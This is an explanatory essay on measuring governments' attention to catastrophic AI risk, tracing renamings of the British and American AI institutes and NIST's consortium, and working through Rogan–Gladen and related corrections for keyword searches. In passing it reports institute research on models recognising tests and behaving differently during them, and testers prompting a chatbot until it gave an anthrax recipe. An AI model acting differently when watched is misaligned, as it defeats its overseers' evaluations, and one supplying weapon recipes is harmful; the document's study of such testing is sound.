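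Coders will still disagree about some documents because the policies themselves are vague. An analyst can report the count with and without those documents, and correct separately for ordinary coding mistakes.

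## Telling a change of name from a change of policy

Anyone who tracks attention to catastrophic risk over several years has to deal with relabelling, which means replacing the name or term used for a body, programme or policy, whether or not its content changes. Governments have relabelled a lot since 2025. Britain and the United States both removed "Safety" from the names of their institutes that test advanced AI models, so an analyst who searched for that word might conclude that both countries were losing interest in the subject.

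To find out what actually changed, the analyst can ignore the name and compare six things before and after:

- the remit, meaning what official documents tell the body to do;
- the risks those documents name;
- the budget;
- the number and expertise of the staff;
- the body's powers, such as whether companies must give it access to their models;
- the work it publishes.

The figures and documents must be comparable. A four-year budget can't be compared with a one-year budget, and a minister's speech will often make a change sound bigger than a legal notice does. A report published a month after a renaming probably describes work done before it. The analyst should also judge whether policy changed across everything the body does and, separately, whether it changed in the body's work on catastrophic risk, because the answers can differ.

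A new name may change what a body does. Officials choose names to announce their priorities, and job applicants, companies and foreign governments respond to them. But any such change should appear in at least one of the six comparisons, so giving the name separate weight would count the same change twice.

### A new word for AI

An order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 is almost purely a change of name. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. It doesn't change the agencies' legal authority, fund new work or require anyone to alter old documents. The one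 part that could lead to a change of policy gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

The order still makes it harder to search for documents on catastrophic risk. Scientists already use "superintelligence" for AI that is better than humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out. Segerie's team searched the UN submissions for that word, among others. An exact search for it would miss the two-word spelling, but a search that allows for a space could now return almost anything an American agency publishes about AI.

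Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives signed a separate "SI" accord at about the same time as the order. An analyst would have to classify the accord by what the companies promised, because it shares only the abbreviation with the order.

### Britain's institute and its remit

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a very wide remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a plan to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI.

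The institute's plans for testing were more specific. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* refers to three areas of risk: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. The planned tests included "human uplift" evaluations, which measure how much more an AI system helps someone do harm than existing tools such as internet search do. A summary by the trade association techUK (2024) adds a fourth area, safeguards, which are the protections meant to stop a model from giving such help.

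Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Yet it states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and it announces a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

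Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government therefore claimed to have placed work on bias outside the institute, not to have abandoned it.

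The six comparisons give this result:

| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | All risks of advanced AI, including bias and misinformation | The most serious risks, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| Risks named | Misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from the models themselves |
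| Budget | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute | £360 million |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers in early 2024 | About 100 employees in 2026 |
| Powers | Not a regulator | Not a regulator |
| Published work | Joint test of a model with the US institute | Tests of new models, a study of political persuasion |

The budget and staff figures suggest growth, though neither pair is strictly comparable. The first budget figure, from Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025), is the funding that the government announced for the taskforce in early 2023. The £360 million (about $480 million) comes from a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in 2026. It can't be an annual figure, because the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times the $10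 million that its American counterpart receives. The first staff figure, from an early progress report by the UK AI Safety Institute, counts only technical researchers, while the later one covers all employees.

### A new label or a narrower remit?

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, supported the first reading, saying in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The testing since then fits this account well. The Indian Express describes staff bombarding a chatbot with automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax, the kind of misuse the institute had planned to study in 2023. Staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

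Kraus accepts that the renaming could be largely cosmetic, but considers the exclusion of bias a retreat from the government's 2023 pledge. The government did make that pledge, and Hogarth's account leaves out some of the early work. The institute had recruited the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. But "societal impacts" covers much more than bias, and none of this evidence shows how much work on bias the institute ever did. Kyle and Kraus could both be right, because the staff could have carried on much as before even if the government had dropped a promise.

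The institute's remit no longer includes bias but includes more work on fraud and child abuse images, so even "narrower" isn't quite accurate. Like bias, these subjects are far from catastrophic in the sense used here. Some research on societal harm also continued. In 2025 the institute published a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. The study may have begun under the old name, but in 2026 The Indian Express still listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main subjects.

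Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, saw the renaming as a turn towards defence. Khlaaf pointed to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to AI systems being approved for military use before they were ready. The six comparisons are poor at detecting superficial checks, which can look the same as thorough ones in a remit or a budget. The AI Security Institute's published work is the best place to look, but the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

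The institute kept the part of its remit that concerns catastrophic risk. The press release mentions chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, so a coder who read nothing else might record that the institute had dropped that subject. But in his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves", and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Its researchers have since studied whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them. By November 2026 the institute had warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

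An analyst who studies all the harms of AI should record a change of policy in February 2025, because one institute stopped covering bias. For an analyst who counts only catastrophic risk, the evidence suggests that work on it continued under a new name and probably grew.

### The American institute's two new names

The American case is harder because the name and the policy changed at different times. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

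The six tasks in the statement are less dramatic. CAISI was to do the following:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test for capabilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- look for vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
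- coordinate testing with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, including by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Some of this continued existing work. In 2024 the institute had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to their models under those agreements. The institute had also set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government. Government Technology reported at the time that the group would test models for risks in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and radiological, chemical and biological security.

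Both arrangements continued after the name changed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and a renegotiation of earlier ones. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The TRAINS Taskforce was still giving feedback. CAISI also still had someone with the title of head of AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

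Commentators disagreed in June 2025 about whether the American institute's new name meant a new policy, much as they had over the British institute. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Kraus saw the task of resisting foreign regulation as a new focus.

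MacKenzie's reading is better supported for catastrophic risk. Under the 2025 statement, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and two of these three examples concern weapons or pathogens that could cause mass deaths. But the word "demonstrable" could discourage work on dangers that nobody has yet observed. The statement doesn't mention loss of control, but the areas announced for the TRAINS Taskforce didn't include it either, so the omission is weak evidence of a change of policy.

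Kraus offers a plausible reason for dropping the word "safety" and keeping the tests. Some Republicans believe that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" connected with censorship about race and gender. The White House's AI Action Plan later recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An administration with these views could dislike the institute's name without objecting to tests for chemical weapons.

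The more serious changes came later:

| Date | New name? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Yes, CAISI | A new task of resisting foreign regulation |
| April 2026 | No | The White House removed the director, Collin Burns, after four days |
| June 2026 | No | The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models |
| Autumn 2026 | Yes, CAISSI | Very little |
| By November 2026 | No | Officials had to report informally to a White House office |

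The centre took the name CAISSI after Trump's September order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks that are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Someone who looked for policy changes on the dates of the renamings would find the new task in 2025 and nothing in 2026, and would miss the months when the centre lost its director and much of its public voice.

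Transformer concluded in July 2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden, but that officials had sidelined it. It had only a minor role, for example, when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and, according to two former officials, reported informally to the White House. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more prominence and money.

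Publishing did not stop completely. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. By December NIST was also listing a set of practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft called "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift". If "uplift" means what the British institute took it to mean, the draft concerns help with harmful tasks, possibly including weapons. A search of titles for "AI" or "safety" would miss the draft.

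Budgets are difficult to compare even within one year. The Associated Press gives the centre's allocation as $10 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding, and the Associated Press reports about eight times. Both ratios are consistent with a British budget of $80 million to $90 million if Transformer used the $15 million figure. An analyst who took $15 million from one article and $10 million from another could wrongly report that the American centre's budget had been cut by a third.

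### The consortium that dropped "safety"

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that work on ways to measure AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) announced the consortium and listed 17 areas in which members might contribute expertise, including "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness".

In 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed these three terms from its instructions to partners and had asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". EMEA Tribune's reprint of the report, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, also says that the new agreement no longer mentioned tools for tracing where content came from or labelling synthetic content. A reprint isn't a second source, so the claim needs checking against NIST's own documents.

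The October 2026 version of NIST's invitation to new members supports the main point. It lists only 11 areas of expertise. Ten were on the 2023 list, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI" where necessary, and the eleventh is security vulnerabilities. The list no longer includes the three terms in WIRED's report, trustworthy AI, socio-technical methodologies, human-AI teaming, or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

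The invitation can't confirm everything in WIRED's report. NIST created the web page in December 2025, so the page doesn't show when the terms disappeared. It also omits the request about ideological bias, but WIRED was describing an agreement with partners, which could include requests that a public invitation leaves out.

The deletion's effect on work on catastrophic risk is also unclear. The 2023 notice lists "AI Safety" as one item among many and doesn't define it, so members could have offered expertise in anything from product defects to loss of control. The loss of "AI Red Teaming" may matter more, since testers use red teaming to see whether a model will help someone build a weapon. But the list still includes testing and evaluation, which could cover red teaming.

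On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. In the legal notice, NIST (2026) announced a "retitling", a revised scope and a "refocused direction". In its press release, NIST described the new scope as an expansion, with more emphasis on innovation, adoption and the use of American technology. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* adds that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue". Unlike the British government, NIST openly presented the new name as part of a change in policy.

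One of the six new task groups, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group that had lapsed in the old consortium. NIST therefore removed "safety" from the title and revived work on weapons in the same announcement, so anyone who judged the consortium by its title would get the direction of change wrong. However, the group is meant only to share insights on measurement and evaluation, and its members don't have to act on the dangers they find.

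Another group still works on a subject that many people would have expected to disappear. With IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, it studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. NIST presents this work as a way to make the models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. A problem classed under "safety" or "responsible AI" in one document can therefore be classed under performance in another.

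FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot compare its achievements before and after the change of name. This may not improve much, because the amended agreement limits members' public comments about the consortium to a short fixed statement. For now, an analyst can compare the remit and the risks named, but should leave the comparison of published work blank.

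### When the word and the substance both go

In the case of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, the absence of the word "safety" did reflect an absence of the subject. Kraus counted no uses of the word in the Statement on AI for Prosperity that G7 leaders issued in June 2025, and then read the statement to check whether it discussed safety in other words.

The leaders mostly promised to promote prosperity, meet AI's demand for energy and help small businesses adopt the technology. The main dangers they mentioned were strain on power grids and some people being excluded from the benefits. Kraus found no mention of AI-powered biological threats or deepfake fraud.

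A statement has no staff, budget or powers, so we can only compare the risks named and what the signatories promise to do. In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It covered tests for biological threats, investment in cybersecurity and evaluations of whether models could replicate themselves. The 2025 statement has nothing similar. Kraus also shows that risk had not always been prominent before then. In its documents of 2016 to 2018, the G7 was mainly enthusiastic about AI, although in a 2018 text it encouraged industry to address safety, security and bias.

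This one document is limited evidence. A statement about prosperity will naturally focus on benefits. Kraus also describes the process that produced the 2023 code as ongoing, so the G7 had not necessarily withdrawn its earlier advice. A count of new documents would show attention falling to zero in 2025, even though the amount of guidance still available to companies might not have changed.

Kraus cites the statement as evidence that liberal democracies are retreating from AI safety. Kraus also cites the Paris AI summit of February 2025, NATO's plan to adopt new technology faster, and the British and American renamings. Kraus attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, but also to lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI is profitable. France, for instance, turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election.

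The argument is persuasive for AI risks in general. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because Kraus counts the loss of work on bias and misinformation as a retreat from safety, and the two institutes continued to test for weapons and cyberattacks. Kraus acknowledges that several institutes were still cooperating on such tests, but describes continued efforts to reduce risk as "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". The article dates from August 2025, so it predates developments such as the British government's 2026 proposals on loss of control.

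### How a database repeats the mistake

Analysts often get their information about government bodies from databases whose compilers have already decided what a renaming meant. One of the largest, the OECD's Policy Navigator, covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) gets two things wrong about the British renaming.

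The first error is the date. The entry puts the renaming in January 2025, but Kyle announced it on 14 February, a few days after the Paris summit. At that summit, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. An analyst relying on the OECD's date would rule out the summit as an influence on the renaming. The correct date makes that influence possible but doesn't prove it.

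The second error is to describe the change as a broadening. According to the OECD, the new name reflected "a broader mandate" that added AI-enabled cyber threats, offensive capabilities and adversarial uses to the original work on safety. The government, however, had described a clearer focus that excluded bias and freedom of speech. The institute had also planned to test for misuse of AI from the beginning, so that work was not new in 2025. Calling the mandate broader has some basis, because the criminal misuse team was new, but the OECD doesn't mention that team or the exclusion of bias.

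An analyst who used the entry to track how governments' attention to AI risk changed in early 2025 would record that Britain expanded its institute's mandate in January. According to the government's own documents, the mandate lost one subject and gained another in February. A language model classifying the entry would probably make the same mistake, since it would be reading the OECD's account and not the government's. The entry's "AI Safety" tag helps people find the institute under its old name but doesn't show whether the institute works on biased software or biological weapons.

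## Calculating how far ambiguous words move an estimate

An analyst can get a good estimate from a search that misclassifies many documents, provided they know how often it goes wrong. Epidemiologists rely on this when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The same correction works for documents, with a keyword search in place of the medical test.

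In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, 100 deal with catastrophic risk. A search for "safety" finds 70 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. That makes 160 documents, which gives an estimated share of 16% when the true share is 10%.

### From the true share to the observed share and back

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p* is the true share of documents on catastrophic risk, here 0.10.
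- *s* is the sensitivity of the search, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70.
- *f* is its specificity, here 810 out of 900, or 0.90.
- *a* is the observed share, meaning the keyword estimate, here 0.16.

Relevant documents make up a share *p* of the corpus, and the search catches a fraction *s* of them, which adds *s* × *p* to the observed share. The other documents make up 1 − *p*. The search wrongly catches a fraction 1 − *f* of those, which adds (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*). Together:

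*a* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)

In the invented corpus this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16.

In practice the analyst knows *a* and wants *p*. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *a* + *f* − 1 = *p* × (*s* + *f* − 1), so:

*p* = (*a* + *f* − 1) / (*s* + *f* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Here it gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, the true share.

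The numerator is the observed share minus 10%, the share of the corpus that the search would return if no document were relevant. The denominator is 60 points, the difference between the hit rates for relevant documents (70%) and irrelevant ones (10%). Each extra percentage point of true attention therefore raises the observed share by only 0.6 of a point.

The share of documents that a search classifies correctly can't replace *s* and *f*. The "safety" search classifies about 880 of the 1,000 documents correctly. A rule that never counts a document would classify 900 correctly, but would give an estimate of zero. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2022) gives a similar example from research on war. The rule "war never occurs" is correct for over 99% of pairs of countries in any given year, but it is useless for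 studying war.

### When officials change the word

Suppose that 40 of the 70 relevant documents replace "safety" with "security", as Britain did in the name of its institute, and that nothing else changes. A search for "safety" then finds 30 relevant documents and the same 90 irrelevant ones. The observed share drops from 16% to 12%, so attention to catastrophic risk appears to have fallen by a quarter, although the true share is still 10%.

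An analyst who corrects the new figure with the old error rates makes it worse. The result is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60, or 3.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 12%. The 70% sensitivity described how authors used "safety" before the change. Sensitivity is now 30%, so the correction gives 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%. The analyst therefore has to measure the error rates again after a relabelling.

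Adding "security" to the search recovers the lost documents. The longer list of terms finds 80 relevant documents, including 10 that had always used only "security", but it also finds 250 irrelevant ones.

| Search | Relevant documents caught | Irrelevant documents caught | Observed share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety", before the change | 70 | 90 | 16% | 70% | 90% | 44% |
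| "Safety", after the change | 30 | 90 | 12% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| "Safety" or "security", after the change | 80 | 250 | 33% | 80% | 72% | 24% |

The longer list would also have shown 33% before the change, so it creates no false trend, but it makes attention look more than three times as high as it is. Correcting for the list's own error rates brings its estimate to 10% as well.

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, call such changes of vocabulary "conversational drift". One of their examples is "gay marriage", which supporters now often call "marriage equality". Someone who kept searching for the old phrase would lose supporters faster than opponents and misjudge public opinion. The same could happen with AI policy. If the officials most worried about weapons are the first to switch to "security", anyone who counts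 only documents that say "safety" will underestimate how worried governments are.

### When the corpus fills up with another subject

An estimate can also go wrong when the documents on catastrophic risk don't change. If 200 child-protection bills are added to the original corpus and 180 of them use "safety", the search finds 340 of 1,200 documents. The observed share rises from 16% to 28.3%, an increase of about three-quarters. But the number of documents on catastrophic risk is still 100, so the true share falls from 10% to 8.3%.

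The old error rates again give the wrong estimate, (0.283 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60, or 30.6%, this time because specificity has changed. The search now excludes 830 of the 1,100 irrelevant documents, so specificity has fallen from 90% to 75.5%. Using the new value gives the correct 8.3%.

Even the new rates are right only for the whole corpus. Applied to just the original 1,000 documents, they produce an estimate of −19% for the true share, and applied to just the 200 bills, they produce 144%. These errors cancel when the groups are combined. An analyst comparing legislatures therefore needs separate error rates for each. Edwards and colleagues likewise recommend separate rates when a medical test performs differently across groups of patients.

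Impossible results like these show that the error rates don't fit the observed share, either because the analyst measured them on different documents or because a small sample was unrepresentative. A wrong result between 0% and 100%, such as the 3.3% after the relabelling, is harder to notice.

### Why a weak search gives wide margins

The denominator, *s* + *f* − 1, determines how much any mistake in the error rates affects the estimate. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect search, and 0 for a search that returns relevant and irrelevant documents equally often. At 0 the formula gives no estimate, because the observed share would be the same whatever the true share was.

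In the original corpus, J is 0.6. If the analyst puts specificity at 91% when it is 90%, the corrected estimate is 11.5% instead of 10%. After the relabelling, J is 0.2, and the same mistake gives an estimate of 14.3%, while putting specificity at 88% gives an estimate of zero.

A formula for the variance shows the same effect. Suppose the analyst hand-codes *m* relevant documents and *r* others to estimate *s* and *f*, and the search covers the whole corpus. Then, approximately:

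variance of *p* = [*s*(1 − *s*)*p*² / *m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)² / *r*] / (*s* + *f* − 1)²

Edwards and colleagues include a third term for studies that test only a sample of the population. That term drops out here because the search covers every document.

A random sample of 200 documents would contain about 20 relevant ones and 180 others. With these numbers, the part in square brackets is 0.00051 both before and after the relabelling. The standard error is the square root of this number divided by J, so the fall in J alone raises it from 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 3% to 17% before the relabelling and about −12% to 32% after it.

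Negative limits indicate that this simple interval is a crude approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* shows that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly. Several common alternatives treat *s* and *f* as known, which they rarely are in a study of documents.

Simulation is a better way to get an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. It resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. The spread of the results gave the interval. It resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper aren't independent. An analyst of AI policy should likewise resample whole defence acts, not individual sections. The method still assumes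 that error rates are constant across the set, so it would not have detected the relabelling.

Searches for rare subjects need extremely high specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is relevant, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the hits wrong. Someone who counts only documents on human extinction may be close to that situation.

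### Two ways to correct, and when each fails

The analyst could skip the Rogan–Gladen correction and report the share of relevant documents in the random sample of 200. The standard error would be 2.1 points, which is smaller than the corrected estimate's standard error with the same sample.

There is a second correction that does slightly better still. It uses the precision of the search and its miss rate, meaning the share of documents without a hit that are relevant after all. In the original corpus, precision is 70 out of 160, and the miss rate is 30 out of 840. The estimate is:

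*p* = precision × *a* + miss rate × (1 − *a*)

This gives 7% + 3% = 10%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. After the relabelling, the standard error rises to 2.1 points, the same as for hand-coding alone, because the search for "safety" now adds almost no information.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods for statistical agencies. It cites a proof that the second is always more accurate when the hand-coded documents are a random sample of the corpus being measured. But agencies often can't afford to code a new sample every month, so they reuse an old one. The second method is then biased if the true share has changed, because precision depends on how common the subject is. A larger old sample wouldn't reduce this bias.

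The table shows what happens in the invented corpus if the analyst reuses the original figures. In the last row, the number of relevant documents among the 1,000 doubles to 200, but authors use "safety" as before.

| What changed | Observed share | True share | Corrected with old *s* and *f* | Corrected with old precision and miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 documents switch to "security" | 12% | 10% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
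| 200 child-protection bills join the corpus | 28.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Relevant documents double | 22% | 20% | 20% | 12.4% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction works with old figures only in the last case, where attention changed and language didn't. Meertens and colleagues assume that error rates stay stable for a short time, such as from one month or quarter to the next. That is plausible for their example of spotting solar panels in aerial photographs, since a panel looks much the same in spring as in winter, but it is a poor assumption for AI policy over several years. The second correction is closer in the two middle rows but still wrong, and the analyst could not have detected the error from either method.

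A third method, called PPI++, starts from the hand-coded share and adjusts it if the signal word is unusually common or rare in the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes it as an alternative to Rogan–Gladen for correcting the verdicts of language models. Suppose 12% of the documents in a random sample are relevant and 20% contain "safety", compared with 16% of the whole corpus. The sample probably has too many relevant documents as well. With a weight of 0.4, which is about right for this corpus, the estimate is 12% + 0.4 × (16% − 20%) = 10.4%. The method chooses the weight to reduce the variance, and after the relabelling the best weight falls to about 0.17. A bad signal word therefore has little influence on the result, whereas Rogan–Gladen magnifies the word's errors.

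*A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) extends the equation for *a* to many words at once, without classifying individual documents. Hand-coded documents show how often each combination of words occurs in each category. A computer then looks for the mix of categories that best reproduces how often those combinations occur in the whole corpus. With one word and two categories, the method is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

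Using more words makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them, but the method still assumes that documents in a category use words as the hand-coded ones did. Jerzak and colleagues identify two ways this assumption fails. In "emergent discourse", words or meanings appear that the coded documents lack, and in "vanishing discourse", old ones disappear. Their improved version partly compensates by favoring coded documents that resemble the uncoded ones, and it usually did better than other methods in tests on 73 datasets. It can't help much if no coded document uses "security" in the new sense.

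### Choosing the words

People are bad at thinking of search terms. King and colleagues asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 Twitter posts containing "healthcare". The median list had eight words. The lists contained 149 different words in total, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list. In a second test, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the figure was 59%. No two people produced the same list.

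When King and colleagues measured the mood of the posts about the bombing retrieved with each keyword list, the public conversation appeared very negative with some lists and fairly positive with others. They conclude that changing the list could produce almost any finding from the same data. Two analysts could likewise reach very different results if one thinks of "safety" and "frontier" and the other thinks of "pathogen" and "human control".

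But people easily recognise a good term, so King and colleagues let a computer make the suggestions. The analyst starts with a small set of documents that are certainly on the subject. The computer learns to distinguish these from a larger collection. The documents in the collection that it misclassifies as members of the small set probably deal with the same subject in other words. The computer produces one list of the words most typical of those documents and another of words typical of everything else, and the analyst picks from both.

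For AI policy, the small set could be the documents that coders have already classified as dealing with catastrophic risk. The computer might then suggest "tipping point" or "irreversible", and the second list might include words for excluding documents, such as "parent". The tests were on short social media posts, so long laws on several subjects may give messier suggestions. The method also finds words without measuring how often they mislead, so even a better list would still need error rates.

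In *Text as Data*, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argue more generally that automated methods for political texts need validating each time someone applies them to a new problem. A word list that worked well on technical papers about AI alignment may fail on bills in the Idaho Legislature.

### Drawing and coding the validation sample

A validation sample is a set of documents that people code by hand to check how often the search is right. It has to include documents without a hit, because coding only the hits measures the search's precision but not how many relevant documents it missed.

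There can be good reasons to study only the documents that a keyword search finds (the hits). *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of road crashes for harm to pregnant women and applied its correction only within the hits. About one report in 1,000 was relevant, so a correction across all reports would have been too unstable to use, while 78% of the hits were real cases. This is a sensible way to count the cases that a search can find, but in AI policy it would leave out documents like the joint UN submission on "unacceptable risks", which the analyst also wants to count.

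The analyst should first divide the corpus by period and jurisdiction. A known renaming is a good place to start a new period, and jurisdictions should be kept separate if their documents are in different languages or cover very different subjects. The analyst then splits each group into documents with and without a hit, and draws a random sample from each part. With two periods and three jurisdictions, there are 12 parts, so drawing 40 documents from each means reading 480.

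Jerzak and colleagues note that, for convenience, researchers sometimes code documents only from the start of a period, or only recent ones. Sampling from the whole period is safer because the analyst can then see words enter and fall out of use. If money is short, coding fewer documents from each year is better than skipping the years after a renaming.

Drawing roughly equal numbers of hits and non-hits is efficient, but it distorts the estimate of sensitivity unless the analyst weights the results. Suppose the analyst codes 80 of the original corpus's 160 hits and 84 of its 840 other documents. If the sample is typical, 35 of the hits and 3 of the others will be relevant. The search seems to have caught 35 of 38 relevant documents, a sensitivity of 92%. But each coded hit represents two documents, and each coded non-hit represents ten. The search therefore caught about 70 relevant documents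 and missed about 30, so its true sensitivity is 70%.

Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. In *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) give an example of a program that searches patients' records for a disease. Its sensitivity appears to be 94% but is 62% after weighting. They also show why a purely random sample is a poor alternative when few records match. If 2% of patients have the disease, a sample of 500 records will include about ten patients who have it. If the program finds nine of those ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to over 99%.

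A drawback of weighting is that each relevant document found among the non-hits has a large effect on the estimate. In the invented sample, finding four instead of three would raise the estimate of the true share from 10% to 11%. It therefore helps to read more non-hits than hits, and to concentrate on the non-hits most likely to be relevant, which the analyst could identify with a language model or a long list of extra words. The estimate remains valid if the analyst records each document's chance of being chosen and weights the document accordingly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that error rates from a convenient set of examples can be wrong for the whole collection, especially if the difficult cases are concentrated in one part of it.

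The people who code the sample should follow the written rules on harm, scale and cause, and they shouldn't know which documents the search found. A coder who knows that a document contains "safety" may look harder for a catastrophe in it. Halterman and Keith's simulation showed that no correction removes the mistakes coders make because of an incomplete codebook.

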